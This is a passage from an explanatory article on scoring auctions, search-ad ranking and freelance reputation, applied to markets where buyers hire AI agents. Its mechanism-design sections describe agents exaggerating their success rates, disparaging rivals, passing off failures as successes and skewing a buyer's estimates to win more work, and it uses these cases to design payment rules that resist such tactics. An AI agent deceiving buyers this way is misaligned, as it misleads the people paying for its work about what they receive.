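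Asker and Cantillon simulated auctions with two suppliers to measure how much more the buyer would get from the best possible procedure than from a scoring auction that rewards quality at its true value. In the example above, this difference was 1.7, and the reduced-reward rule captured all of it. In the simulations, the best scoring rule captured more than two thirds of the difference on average. It did worst when suppliers with low fixed costs tended to have high costs of adding quality, and in one such case it captured only 13%. A simple rule that credited quality at 95% of its value captured about 60% when the discount changed the suppliers' chances of winning. When the discount changed only the quality they delivered, the rule was not clearly better than full credit.

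### Menus, beauty contests and bargaining

A buyer can take quality into account without publishing a scoring formula. In a menu auction, each supplier submits a list of price and quality combinations, and the buyer picks the one it likes best. An AI agent could, for example, offer a quick answer for one price and a carefully checked answer for a higher one. In a beauty contest, the buyer tells suppliers that quality matters but not how much, and each supplier makes a single offer.

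The weakness of a beauty contest is that suppliers have to guess what the buyer wants. Suppose a supplier with *θ* = 1 does not know whether the buyer values a unit of quality at 10 or at 6. The right quality would be 10 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the supplier offers 8 as a compromise, the total value falls by 2 in either case.

Asker and Cantillon compare a scoring auction that uses the buyer's true preferences with these procedures and with price-only auctions that set a minimum quality. The table shows how the buyer fares under each alternative.

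| Alternative | Open bidding in rounds | Sealed bids, winner matches the second-best offer | Sealed bids, winner delivers its own offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu auction | Same as scoring | Same as scoring | Depends on the buyer |
| Beauty contest | Same as scoring | Worse | Not ranked |
| Minimum quality, lowest price | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Equal results make the alternatives to scoring auctions look better than they are. A beauty contest with open bidding matches a scoring auction only if suppliers keep trying new combinations of price and quality for many rounds, and preparing long menus of these combinations takes suppliers time and money.

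Menus can be better than a scoring auction when the winner delivers its own offer. To stop a buyer with a strong taste for quality from choosing the low-end option, suppliers make that option worse and cut the price of the high-end one. In a version with two types of buyer, the type that cares more about quality therefore does at least as well with menus as with a scoring auction, and the reverse holds for the other type. But if only quality-loving buyers ask for menus, suppliers can infer their taste from the request, and the advantage disappears.

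Diagon and NEAR Agent Market both resemble beauty contests, because the buyer chooses among single offers without a published formula. The winner's own bid sets its pay, or at least a ceiling on it, which is the case that Asker and Cantillon do not rank. Sellers still have to guess the buyer's taste, and language models have so far done this poorly. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 models as sellers in repeated sealed-bid auctions where customers' preferences were hidden and could shift suddenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at winning customers and Claude Opus 4.6 among the best at making a profit. Even the strongest model earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight. No seller could have earned all of it without knowing customers' preferences in advance, and newer models have since been released. Models that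 learned fastest before a shift in demand were typically the slowest to revise their beliefs after it.

Bargaining with suppliers one at a time gives a buyer more freedom over the details of the job but less competition. Asker and Cantillon simulated bargaining in which the buyer could not return to a supplier after talks broke down. In 18 of 19 main cases, the buyer did worse on average than with a scoring auction based on its true preferences. Bargaining did well when suppliers had nearly equal fixed costs, and it did better overall when suppliers with low costs of one kind tended to have low costs of the other. It also improved greatly if the buyer could go back to an earlier supplier, which restores some of the competition.

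Manelli and Vincent argue for approaching suppliers one at a time when the buyer cannot put quality in a contract. Their argument does not contradict this, because in a scoring auction every supplier has to deliver the quality in its bid.

### The shape of the formula

The formulas so far subtract price from a measure of quality. In the simplest version, a linear rule, each extra point of quality is worth the same amount of money. Delaware, Idaho and Oregon use linear rules for some public works. Alaska, Colorado, Florida and most public buyers in Japan instead divide the price by the quality score and choose the bid with the lowest price per unit of quality.

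Price per quality is a special case of a log-linear rule, which scores an offer as *w* log *q* − log *p*. It sets *w* = 1, so 10% more quality makes up for a 10% higher price. A larger *w* gives quality more weight. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) lists another form, the quality discount, which multiplies the price by a number that falls as quality rises.

The shape of the scoring rule can change the winner. Suppose a buyer values each unit of quality at 10 and receives two offers, quality 6 for 36 and quality 10 for 68. The first costs 6 per unit and the second 6.8, so the first wins under the price-per-quality rule. But the second is worth 32 to the buyer net of its price, and the first only 24. A ratio ignores how much the buyer gains from more quality in a single job. If quality means the chance of success, the ratio is the average cost per success. As with agents A and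 B, that is the right measure only when the buyer can keep retrying.

Scoring bids by price per unit of quality also changes how suppliers bid. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a supplier's most profitable quality then depends on the score it has to meet. If the winner may charge *s* per unit of quality, it raises quality until the next unit costs *s* to provide. Weaker competition allows a higher *s*, so it leads to higher quality as well as higher prices.

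Without fixed costs, the rule fails because a supplier with cost *θq*²/2 has an average cost of *θq*/2 per unit of quality, so it can always improve its score by offering lower quality. Unless the buyer sets a minimum quality, the supplier will offer almost nothing for almost no money. If both suppliers in the example also have a fixed cost of 18, the supplier with *θ* = 1 has its lowest average cost, 6 per unit, at a quality of 6. The other supplier's lowest average cost is about 8.5 per unit. In a second-score auction, the first supplier wins and may charge about 8.5 per unit. It maximizes its profit by delivering a quality of about 8.5 for a total price of about 72.

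First-score and second-score auctions no longer give the same result. Hanazono and colleagues find that the expected price per unit of quality is lower in a second-score auction. A supplier that can charge more per unit also sells more units, so its profit rises faster and faster with the score it has to meet. It is therefore willing to risk losing a first-score auction for a chance at a larger profit. The first-score auction can still suit a buyer that wants high quality, because under fairly general conditions it produces more quality on average. For some cost functions, it does so at the same or a lower expected price.

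Under-rewarding quality also helps buyers that score bids by price divided by quality. Hanazono and colleagues suggest subtracting a small fixed sum from each price before dividing, which works like a subsidy to the winner's fixed costs. If the buyer subtracts 2 in the example, the losing supplier's best score falls from 8.5 to 8. The winner then delivers quality 8 for 66, or 8.25 per unit of quality instead of 8.5.

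### Evidence from Russian procurement

Russian public buyers used a linear formula from 2011 to 2013. Andreyanov's *Mechanism Choice in Scoring Auctions* studies 3,228 of these first-score auctions for training, research, legal services, technical design and security. The price part of the score was the percentage discount from the reserve price, and the quality part ran from 0 to 100. The price weight was either 0.8 or 0.55. Ten more quality points could therefore offset a price increase of 2.5% of the reserve price when the weight was 0.8, and 8.2% when it was 0.55.

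In all five fields, winners offered smaller discounts when the price weight was lower. In legal services, for example, the average winning discount was 52% with a price weight of 0.8 and 17% with a weight of 0.55. Winners' quality scores were higher with the lower price weight in every field except security. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weight, because officials may have chosen it to suit the contract.

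Andreyanov estimated firms' costs from their bids and simulated how the same firms would bid under linear and log-linear rules with many different weights. For every log-linear rule, some linear rule produced the same average quality score and a larger discount. Switching from the actual linear rule to the log-linear rule that produced the same average quality score would have reduced the discount by 0.4% to 3.9%, depending on the group of contracts.

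Switching to a plain price-per-quality rule had a much larger effect in some groups, because it also changed how much quality counted. In technical design with a price weight of 0.8, the switch raised the average quality score by 19% and cut the discount by 47%. Choosing the right weight therefore seems to matter more than choosing between linear and log-linear formulas.

The linear rule has an advantage because, if firms bid their true costs, it would always choose the firm with the best weighted sum of quality and savings. No other rule could then improve both average quality and average savings. Real bids include a profit margin, and some firms bid the reserve price, but these distortions were too small to reverse the ranking of the rules. This result applies to a buyer that cares only about averages, and one that wants to avoid very bad outcomes might prefer a nonlinear rule.

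### Promised quality and past quality

Quality in the Russian auctions mostly meant a firm's track record. A typical formula for training contracts awarded up to 60 points for the number of people a firm had already taught and up to 40 for its years in business. A firm could not raise this score by planning to spend more on the new contract, so Andreyanov treated quality as fixed. He also accepted the scores as measures of quality, so his results do not show whether firms with higher scores did better work.

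Che's model and the rankings by Asker and Cantillon require quality to be contractible. If it isn't, a scoring auction can lose the buyer money. Suppose the winner in the first example promises quality 10 for 75 and delivers quality 5. Its cost falls from 50 to 12.5, its profit rises from 25 to 62.5, and the buyer has paid 75 for work worth 50. Dishonest suppliers would also win more often. The supplier with *θ* = 2 could promise quality 10 for 30, deliver quality 5 at a cost of 25 and make a profit. Its score of 70 would beat any score an honest supplier could offer without taking a loss.

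Often a contract can specify only part of quality. A buyer hiring an AI agent to fix software can specify a deadline and the tests the code must pass, but security and ease of maintenance are harder to specify. Asker and Cantillon, citing earlier work by Holmström and Milgrom, warn that contracts covering only some aspects of quality can create perverse incentives. For example, an agent that earns points for speed may spend less time on security.

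A buyer that scores suppliers on their track records does not have to rely on promises it cannot verify, because it can check past work before making the award. But the formula can then only select suppliers by their predicted performance. It cannot make a supplier choose the right quality for the current job, and nothing in the bid obliges the winner to work as well as it did before.

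## Weighting bids by the chance of success: search advertising and agents that may fail

When someone uses a search engine, advertisers compete in an auction that weighs price against the chance of success. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. The search engine estimates each ad's click rate, the share of viewers who click on it. A high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns the search engine nothing, just as a cheap agent that always fails is no use to a buyer who needs a task done.

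A search engine sells slots on a page to advertisers, whereas the buyer in a task auction pays agents for work. The search engine also records every click, so it can estimate click rates without asking the advertisers. The buyer of a task may have to ask agents how likely they are to succeed, which gives the agents a reason to exaggerate.

### Ranking ads by bid and click rate

GoTo, which introduced these auctions in 1998, ranked ads purely by bid. According to Lahaie and McAfee, in *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, Google began weighting bids by clicks in 2002, and every major search engine later did the same. In 2007 Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock studied a family of scoring rules that includes both methods:

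bid × (click rate)ˢ

If the exponent *s* is 0, the highest bid wins. If *s* is 1, the score is the bid times the click rate, which is what the advertiser offers per display. Lowering *s* gives the bid more weight relative to quality, like raising the price weight in a task auction. *The Pollution Effect* (2011) also considers exponents above 1, which penalise rarely clicked ads more heavily and are uncommon in practice.

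Suppose ad A bids 1 and has a click rate of 10%, while ad B bids 2 and has a click rate of 4%. At *s* = 1, A wins by 0.10 to 0.08. At *s* = 0.5, B wins by 0.40 to 0.32. The winner changes when the exponent *s* is about 0.76.

The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place. With a single slot, this works like a second-price auction, so advertisers bid what a click is worth to them regardless of the exponent. The table shows the results of 1,000 displays.

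| Exponent *s* | Winner | Price per click | Clicks | Revenue | Value of the clicks to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A | 0.51 | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.8 | A | 0.96 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.5 | B | 1.58 | 40 | 63 | 80 |
| 0 | B | 1.00 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.8 raises revenue because A has to pay more to stay ahead of B. Lowering it to 0.5 gives the slot to B, which reduces both the total value of the clicks and revenue. A search engine that knows the click rates but not the value of each click has to balance these two effects. Che's advice to under-reward quality similarly works by shrinking the strongest bidder's lead.

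Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Revenue Optimization in the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, calculated the effect for two advertisers with click rates of 100% and 50%. Each advertiser's value per click is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The usual rule, with *s* = 1, earns 0.208 per display. The exponent that maximizes revenue, 0.19, earns 0.255, or 23% more. Under the same assumptions, the total value of the clicks falls by about 4%, because the ad with the lower click rate wins too often.

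A minimum price works better. Thompson and Leyton-Brown found that leaving the exponent at 1 and requiring every advertiser to pay at least 0.549 per click earns 0.316, close to the most any auction could earn in this example. The equivalent in a task auction is a maximum price, which may be a better way to save money than giving quality too little weight.

Yahoo began using exponents below 1 in 2007 and called the practice "squashing". Its chief economist, Preston McAfee, explained in The Register's *Yahoo! 'handicaps' its search ad auctions* (2010) that advertisers with very high click rates were hard to beat. Handicapping them gave their rivals a chance to win, and both sides bid more. Yahoo acknowledged that squashing made advertisers and users less satisfied, so it had to limit how much relevance it gave up for revenue.

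Google also used squashing to adjust ad prices, according to The Current's report on Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 antitrust ruling, which described it as one of Google's "pricing knobs." PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that the court also found Google raised prices in small steps to avoid a backlash from advertisers. A marketplace for AI agents that takes a commission on each payment would also profit from higher prices, so buyers have reason to ask who sets the price weight and whether it can change without notice.

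### Allowing for unreliable estimates

An exponent below 1 can also make the ranking more efficient. Clicks are rare, so a high measured click rate is often just luck. The best estimate of an ad's true rate is between its measured rate and the average for similar ads.

Suppose the average click rate is 5%, and the records of ads A and B are so short that the best estimates lie halfway between their measured rates and this average. A's estimated rate is then 7.5% instead of 10%, and B's is 4.5% instead of 4%. Showing A is worth 0.075 and showing B is worth 0.09, so B should win, as it does at *s* = 0.5.

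Lahaie and McAfee show that ranking by bid alone is efficient when there is no data, and that the best exponent on the click rate approaches 1 as data accumulate. They estimated the best exponent for 200 search terms from Yahoo's logs for June 2010. It averaged 0.64 for terms whose ads received fewer than 180 clicks that month and 0.78 for busier ones. These figures apply to measured click rates, and the best exponent could be different for Yahoo's own predictions, which came from machine learning.

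A single exponent also assumes that all bidders have records of about the same length, which is unlikely for AI agents. The buyer can instead adjust each agent's success rate separately. In one standard statistical model, the estimate is a weighted average of the agent's own success rate over *m* jobs, with weight *m*/(*m* + *n*), and the average rate for all agents. The number *n* is larger when agents differ less from one another. With an average success rate of 60% and *n* = 10, an agent that has completed 9 of 10 jobs gets an estimate of 75%, while one that has completed 900 of 1,000 gets 89.7%.

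The advertising formula also applies to tasks if the buyer pays only for success. Suppose a job is worth *V*, and an agent with success rate *p* asks for *b* if it succeeds. The buyer's expected gain is *p* × (*V* − *b*), which is the usual advertising score with *V* − *b* in place of the bid. At their break-even bids from the first section, agents A and B again score 50 and 35 on a job worth 100. B would win if the success rate were raised to a power below about 0.39.

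### Why agents exaggerate

If agents report their own *p*, they may exaggerate it. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a film company with a rendering job worth 300. Three contractors have costs of 100, 150 and 200 and success rates of 50%, 90% and 100%. The second contractor is the best choice, with an expected surplus of 120.

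Suppose the company runs a second-price auction on reported surplus and pays the winner whether or not it succeeds. If the first contractor claims a success rate of 100%, its reported surplus rises from 50 to 200 and it wins. It receives 300 − 120 = 180, spends 100 and makes a profit of 80, although it fails half the time. Every contractor therefore does best by claiming that it is certain to succeed.

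Withholding payment after a failure does not always solve this. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) considers agents that can attempt a job at no cost. If the buyer picks the agent with the highest reported success rate and pays it a fixed sum for success, every agent will still claim 100%, because it has nothing to lose by trying. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) notes that a standard second-price payment has the same flaw, as would any rule under which agents never pay the buyer.

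### Making the winner bear the risk

Porter and colleagues propose a solution in which the payment depends on the outcome and can be negative. Each agent reports its cost *c* and success rate *p*, and the job goes to the agent with the highest reported surplus, *pV* − *c*. Let *W* be the highest surplus reported by any other agent, or zero if none is positive. The winner receives *V* − *W* if it succeeds and pays *W* if it fails.

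With agents A and B and a job worth 100, A wins and *W* is B's surplus of 35. A therefore receives 65 on success and pays 35 on failure. The payment it expects is:

0.9 × 65 − 0.1 × 35 = 55

A expects to earn 15 after its cost of 40. If it reports a success rate of 80% or 100% instead of 90%, it still wins and these payments stay the same, so it gains nothing by lying. If it reports a rate low enough to lose the job, it earns nothing.

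B cannot gain by lying either. If it claims a success rate of 90%, its reported surplus rises to 75 and it beats A. It then receives 50 on success and pays 50 on failure. Because it succeeds only half the time, these payments cancel out on average, leaving B with a loss equal to its cost of 15.

In general, the winner's expected profit is *pV* − *c* − *W*, using its true cost and success rate. This is positive only if the winner's true surplus exceeds the surplus reported by its best rival. In effect, A buys the job for 35 and collects 100 if it succeeds. The buyer ends up with 35 either way, so A bears all the risk.

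This also reduces moral hazard. A cannot gain by taking the job and doing nothing, because it would save 40 but give up an expected payment of 55 and pay a penalty of 35. If an extra check costs 5 and raises its success rate from 90% to 96%, A will pay for the check, because success earns it 100 more than failure.

The rule works less well for jobs with several parts. Suppose a program and its documentation are worth 100 together and nothing separately, and only one agent can do each part. If either agent were missing, the buyer would get nothing, so each can demand nearly 100 and the buyer may pay almost twice what the job is worth. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule can at once always choose the most efficient agents, make honesty the best policy whatever others report, and guarantee that neither the agents nor the buyer expect a loss.

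Another problem arises when one agent can start only after another has finished. The second agent's expected cost and chance of being paid then depend on whether the first told the truth. If the first exaggerated, the second may do better by lying too. Porter and colleagues can still ensure that each agent does best by being honest when the others are honest, but they cannot guarantee this for every lie the others might tell.

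### Agents that cannot pay a penalty

A failure leaves A 75 worse off, because it spends 40 on the attempt and then pays 35. In Porter and colleagues' main example, the winner receives 100 on success and pays 110 on failure, for an expected profit of 19. They assume that agents care only about average profit, but a small developer might stay out of the auction to avoid such losses even if its agent would make money in the long run.

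If agents can avoid paying penalties, the rule stops working. Suppose B claims a success rate of 90% and disappears after a failure. It receives 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it expects to earn 10 after its cost of 15. On an online market, it can then open a new account and try again.

A large enough deposit, paid before the work starts, solves this. In this example, a deposit of 20 is just enough to remove B's expected profit from lying. A deposit of 50 would cover the whole penalty but would exclude some honest agents with little money.

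The buyer could instead add 35 to the winner's payment whether it succeeds or fails, so that A receives 100 on success and nothing on failure. But agents would then lie to win the extra 35. Giving the same sum to every bidder, including the losers, would restore the incentive to be honest, but Porter and colleagues reject this because it would cost the buyer too much.

The penalties can be much smaller if the buyer can verify costs after the work is done. The buyer reimburses the winner's cost and gives each agent a small share of the realised surplus, which is negative after a failure. With a share of 10%, A receives 40 + 6 = 46 on success and 40 − 4 = 36 on failure. B also gains 6 or loses 4, although it does no work.

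B expects to earn 5 if A does the job and only 3.5 if B does, so B has no reason to exaggerate. The buyer keeps an expected 40, compared with 35 under the original rule, and smaller shares would leave the buyer with more. But the method depends on cost records that agents cannot inflate. An agent that buys computing power from its own parent company could profit from the reimbursement itself.

### Disputed outcomes and rivals' opinions

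Outcome-contingent payments also require agreement on what counts as success. In the film company example, one contractor thinks its images are good enough for a feature film and the company disagrees. Under the rule Porter and colleagues propose, the verdict changes the payment between the buyer and A by 100. If A succeeds and the buyer falsely reports a failure, the buyer collects 35 instead of paying 65 and may still keep the work. A has an equally strong incentive to pass off a failure as a success.

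An independent judge or an agreed test can decide whether an attempt succeeded, but agents will then report their chances of passing the test instead of doing the job well. If a test accepts one in five of B's failed attempts, B passes 60% of the time and would honestly report 60%. The buyer will overestimate B unless it knows how often the test is wrong.

Ramchurn and colleagues suggest combining all the agents' opinions of one another into an estimate of each agent's success rate. This could help when an agent overrates its own work, but it also requires agents to rate their competitors.

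In their example, two agents can do a job at no cost. The table shows each agent's honest opinion of itself and its rival, scaled here to a job worth 100. The buyer averages the two opinions of each agent.

| | Success rate of agent 1 | Success rate of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| According to agent 1 | 60% | 100% |
| According to agent 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 80% |

Agent 2 should get the job. But if agent 1 rates agent 2 at 0%, agent 2's average falls to 30% and agent 1 wins. The natural extension of the rule would leave agent 1's opinions out of the calculation of its own payment, so *W* would be 60, based on agent 2's opinion of itself. Agent 1 would then expect to earn 70 − 60 = 10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth.

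To prevent this, Ramchurn and colleagues make the losers' payments depend on the outcome too. Suppose every estimated chance of success lies between 60% and 80%. The buyer can then pay both agents 40 if the job succeeds and charge both 60 if it fails. Each agent expects to earn more if the job goes to whichever of them is more likely to succeed, so neither has a reason to lie about itself or its rival.

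Paying losers as well as the winner can cost the buyer more than the work is worth. To keep the weakest agents in the auction when estimates could be as low as 30%, the buyer would have to pay each of the two agents 70 for success and charge each only 30 for failure. If the winner's true success rate is 80%, the buyer expects to pay 100 in total for work worth 80 on average. The buyer can reduce these payments by adjusting them to the other agents' reports or by letting the weakest agents drop out. Paying losers would also reward false identities in an online market, because someone with ten seller accounts could collect ten payments.

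### Learning by trying bidders

All these rules depend on someone already having a good estimate of each agent's success rate. If B mistakenly believes that it succeeds 90% of the time, it will lose 15 per job under the payments proposed by Porter and colleagues, just as if it had lied. Several of the models in *MarketBench* were overconfident in this way. B's owner might learn from such losses to report a lower rate, but a buyer with many similar jobs can also estimate B's success rate itself.

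Suppose a newcomer costs 15 per attempt, and the buyer thinks it equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 10%. Its expected surplus on a job worth 100 is 35, so A, with 50, is the better choice for a single job. But if the buyer tries the newcomer once and it succeeds, its estimated success rate rises to 82% and its expected surplus to 67, 17 more than A's. If it fails, the buyer goes back to A.

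The trial costs 15 on average and has a 50% chance of leading to a gain of 17 on each later job, so it is worthwhile if the buyer has at least two more jobs to award. A buyer that always chose the agent with the highest current estimate would never run the trial, and the newcomer would remain in a cold start.

This kind of learning conflicts with truthful bidding, because a bid affects what the buyer learns as well as who gets the current job. A newcomer may bid below its cost to win its first jobs and build a track record, so a low bid no longer shows that the bidder is efficient.

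Established agents can manipulate the process too. Suppose the buyer applies the payment rule above using its own estimates of success rates, and initially puts B's at 60% when the true rate is 50%. B's estimated surplus is 45, so A wins but expects to earn only 5 per job. If A overstates its cost for a while, B gets the work and fails more often than the buyer expected. Once the buyer has lowered its estimate for B to 50%, A can bid its true cost again and earn 15 per job.

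To remove this incentive, the buyer would have to adjust A's payments for the effect of its bids on later estimates. That would require knowing how B would have performed on jobs it never attempted. *Exploration via design and the cost of uncertainty in keyword auctions* (2007) is about a similar problem that search engines face with new ads.

One solution is to separate learning from bidding. The buyer first gives every agent the same number of trial jobs at a fixed price. It then stops updating its estimates and uses them in all later auctions. No agent can influence the estimates through its bids, so honest bidding is again the best policy.

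The disadvantage is that trials are expensive and the buyer has to ignore later evidence. Each job that goes to B instead of A loses 15 in surplus. Ten trials of each agent therefore cost 150, and B still has about a 20% chance of looking better than A. With 30 trials each, the cost rises to 450 and that chance falls to about 8%. Counting both the cost of the trials and the expected loss from choosing wrongly, ten trials each are better than 30 if 100 jobs follow, but 30 are better if 1,000 follow.

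To keep bids honest, the buyer has to leave its estimates fixed instead of updating them after every job, so if they are wrong, it keeps hiring the wrong agent. An agent could also use an expensive model during the trials and a cheaper one afterwards, so later payments still have to depend on results.

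## Freelance programming auctions: what buyers pay for reputation

On freelance sites, a buyer posts a job, freelancers name their prices, and the buyer picks any of them, or nobody, without announcing a formula or giving a reason. Economists call this a buyer-determined auction. It is a large-scale version of the beauty contest described by Asker and Cantillon. The sites' records therefore show how people trade off price and quality without a set formula, and usually without calculating success rates.

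In *The Value of Reputation in an Online Freelance Marketplace*, Yoganarasimhan (2013) studied 13,332 auctions for small, mostly technical jobs posted between 2008 and 2010. Each buyer set a maximum price between $10 and $100. Freelancers could submit sealed bids for up to two weeks, and at any point the buyer could hire a bidder, cancel or keep waiting. The site held the winner's payment until the job was finished, offered free arbitration and took a commission.

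Buyers hired someone in 78% of these auctions, and 41% of those who did took the cheapest bid. The share who took the cheapest bid was 52% for jobs with a maximum price of $10 and 38% for jobs with a maximum of $100.

On larger jobs, buyers chose the cheapest bid even less often. *The Role of Quality in Internet Service Markets* (Krasnokutskaya, Song and Tang, 2020) studies another programming market over its first six years, when about 50,000 sellers competed for more than 600,000 projects. The 2017 manuscript concentrates on 24,116 graphics projects posted by American buyers, which averaged $525 and about five bids each. The cheapest bidder won 28% of them. When a buyer chose someone else, the winning bid averaged 56% above the lowest.

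### Inferring quality from wins

The site's records, which include each seller's country, ratings, disputes and missed deadlines, do not explain these choices. When Krasnokutskaya and colleagues compared sellers who looked alike on these measures, the more expensive ones were more likely to win. Buyers presumably prefer lower prices, so they must have seen something that was missing from the data. Sellers sent an average of three private messages per auction, sometimes with samples of their work or a sketch of the proposed code.

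Krasnokutskaya and colleagues compared pairs of long-term sellers from the same region with similar ratings to recover what buyers saw. Suppose two such sellers look for the same kind of work in the same weeks. Seller 1 bids $400 on some jobs that seller 2 skips, and vice versa. Both face the same pool of rivals, so they should win equally often if buyers think equally well of them. If seller 1 wins 20% of the time and seller 2 wins 10%, buyers must prefer seller 1 for some reason other than price. An algorithm combined these comparisons across all the prices that both sellers bid and sorted the sellers into two or three quality groups per region and rating band.

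The next step was to put a money value on each group. In the model, the buyer chooses the seller with the highest value of:

*αq* + *r* + *ε* − *b*

Here *q* is the seller's quality and *α* is the buyer's taste for quality, which averages 1. *r* is the value of the seller's ratings and location, *ε* is how well the seller seems to suit this job, and *b* is the price. If no seller is worth more than the buyer's outside option, such as a local programmer, the buyer hires nobody on the site.

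The price gap at which buyers switch sellers shows how much they value quality. If half of all buyers choose the better of two sellers when that seller charges $200 more, a typical buyer values the difference in quality at about $200.

Sellers who left the site within six months won 38% of the projects but bid too rarely for pairwise comparisons, so the researchers could estimate only how common each quality level was among them.

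### What quality is worth and what it costs

The table shows estimates for long-term sellers with average ratings above 9.9 out of 10, on jobs of $400 to $600. Each percentage is the share of the project's size that an average buyer would pay to hire from that group instead of the lowest group of low-rated South and East Asian sellers.

| Region | Lowest quality | Middle quality | Highest quality |
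|---|---|---|---|
| North America | −1% (12 sellers) | none | 51% (5 sellers) |
| Eastern Europe | −11% (6 sellers) | 26% (65 sellers) | 67% (12 sellers) |
| South and East Asia | none | 11% (50 sellers) | 56% (8 sellers) |

Although all of these sellers had nearly perfect ratings, the average buyer would pay almost $390 more on a $500 job for a seller from the best Eastern European group than for one from the worst. Among the best North American sellers, moving from the lowest rating band to the highest was worth only about 9% of the project's size, or $47 on the same job. With unrecorded quality added, the model could explain 75% of the variation in auction outcomes, up from 18%.

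Buyers also differed in how much they would pay for quality. The average buyer would pay a 51% premium for a top North American seller with high ratings, but the premium ranged from about 20% to 81% across the middle 95% of buyers. A marketplace that gave price the same weight for every buyer would choose winners that many buyers did not want.

Krasnokutskaya and colleagues estimated sellers' costs from their bids by assuming that each seller chose the price that maximised its expected profit. High-quality sellers had higher costs than medium-quality ones. But low-quality sellers often had costs as high as those of high-quality sellers, so an expensive bid could come from either group. This differs from the markets studied by Manelli and Vincent, in which low cost is a sign of low quality.

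A high price could also be a gamble by a seller with high costs. Such a seller cannot compete on price and wins mainly when the buyer happens to like that seller, so it has little reason to cut its profit margin. As a result, bids varied much more than costs did.

### What a price-only auction would cost buyers

*The Role of Quality in Service Markets Organized as Multi-Attribute Auctions*, a 2013 working paper by the same three economists, uses an earlier version of their model to simulate a price-only auction, in which buyers must take the cheapest bid. The 2017 manuscript does not estimate what would happen under that rule.

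| Outcome | Change from letting the buyer choose |
|---|---|
| Average price paid | −5.8% |
| Average quality purchased | −19.5% |
| Buyer's expected utility | −6.5% |
| Total surplus of buyers and sellers | −9.2% |

High-quality sellers rarely win the price-only auction because they cost more, so the buyer mostly gets medium-quality work. The auction also ignores how well a seller suits the particular job. The losses would probably be larger if low-quality sellers were cheaper, as AI agents running on small models often are.

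Checking sellers' quality before a price-only auction only partly makes up for ignoring quality when choosing the winner. In the simulation, admitting only sellers above a minimum quality raised the average quality purchased by 12%. That average was still 10% lower than when buyers chose freely among sellers who had passed the same check.

A minimum standard can even hurt buyers who are free to choose. When Krasnokutskaya and colleagues simulated the buyer-determined auction without the low-quality group, average prices rose by about 5% and buyers' expected utility fell by 8.5%. The excluded sellers had kept other sellers' prices down, and some buyers had been happy with cheap, basic work. The simulation covered only long-term Eastern European sellers with middling ratings. It also assumed that buyers could already recognise poor sellers, and a standard is more useful to buyers who can't.

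Freedom to choose is also worth less to buyers when good sellers don't bid. The 2017 manuscript estimates that buyers gained an average of 75% of a project's size compared with their outside option. In a simulation that replaced all foreign sellers with American sellers of the same quality rank, the gain fell to 57%, almost entirely because sellers bid less often. With participation held fixed, it fell only to 74%. Preparing a bid cost sellers an estimated 8% to 12% of the average cost of doing a project, so those with a poor chance of winning often stayed out.

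### What a better rating earns

Buyers in Yoganarasimhan's study appear to have relied much more on ratings. She models each buyer's daily decision to hire, cancel or wait. The buyers who wait longest tend to be hard to please or to have other options, and a researcher who ignored this could mistake their reluctance to hire anyone for a lack of interest in reputation.

The table shows simulated results for the first seller to bid on a randomly chosen job with a maximum price of $100. The seller bids the same price in every row, so its expected revenue rises only because it wins more often.

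| Seller's price | Change in reputation | Increase in expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | From 1 to 128 ratings, averaging 9 | 35% |
| $50 | From 1 to 128 ratings, averaging 10 | About 50% |
| $100 | Average rises from 8 to 10, with 4 ratings | Almost 50% |
| $100 | Average rises from 8 to 10, with 64 ratings | About 100% |
| $40 | Average rises from 9 to 10, with 64 ratings | 20% |

In the third row, for example, the chance of winning rises from 25% to 37%.

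A better reputation also lets a seller charge more. According to Yoganarasimhan, a seller with six ratings averaging 9.33 who asks for $50 is as attractive to buyers as one with six ratings averaging 10 who asks for $70. The extra two thirds of a point is worth $20, or 40% of the lower price.

Having worked for the buyer before is worth even more. A well-rated stranger who asks for $25 is only as attractive as an equally well-rated former contractor who asks for $80. Such former contractors made up 2% of all bidders but 10% of winners.

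In this model, buyers react to the logarithm of the price, so a given improvement in reputation justifies roughly the same percentage premium on a low bid as on a high one. Their choices therefore roughly follow the log-linear scoring rule described earlier. Buyers with higher maximum prices did not give extra weight to the number of ratings, although the harm from a failed job presumably grows with its value. But all of these jobs were small, and buyers may behave differently when thousands of dollars are at stake.

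Yoganarasimhan's 40% premium for two thirds of a rating point is much larger than the 9% that Krasnokutskaya and colleagues found between their rating bands, but the two studies measure different things. Krasnokutskaya and colleagues separate ratings from the quality that buyers could judge for themselves, while Yoganarasimhan does not observe messages or work samples. If highly rated sellers also send better proposals, some of the premium for good proposals will show up as a premium for ratings. The rating bands are also narrow, and ratings may matter more on jobs too small to justify a long conversation.

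Moreno and Terwiesch (2014), in *Doing Business with Strangers*, analysed more than 1.8 million bids on 270,000 software projects posted between 2001 and 2010. Sellers raised their prices as their ratings improved, but they benefited mainly by winning more work. A fall in reputation made them more likely to leave the site, though this depended on how much they had invested in it. Written praise from earlier buyers had similar effects to numerical ratings and added information the ratings did not contain.

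Ratings still matter when buyers have formal protection against bad work. *Effectiveness of Reputation in Contracting for Customized Production* reports that clients on a large freelance site were less likely to choose unrated sellers, even though contracts, arbitration and the courts were available.

The site's revenue also depends on how buyers use ratings. Yoganarasimhan estimates that removing the rating system would cut revenue by 11%, assuming sellers did not change their behaviour. Attracting more sellers of every kind would reduce cancellations but leave revenue about the same, because competition would lower prices and therefore commissions. Attracting a larger proportion of highly rated sellers would raise revenue, because buyers would choose more expensive bids.

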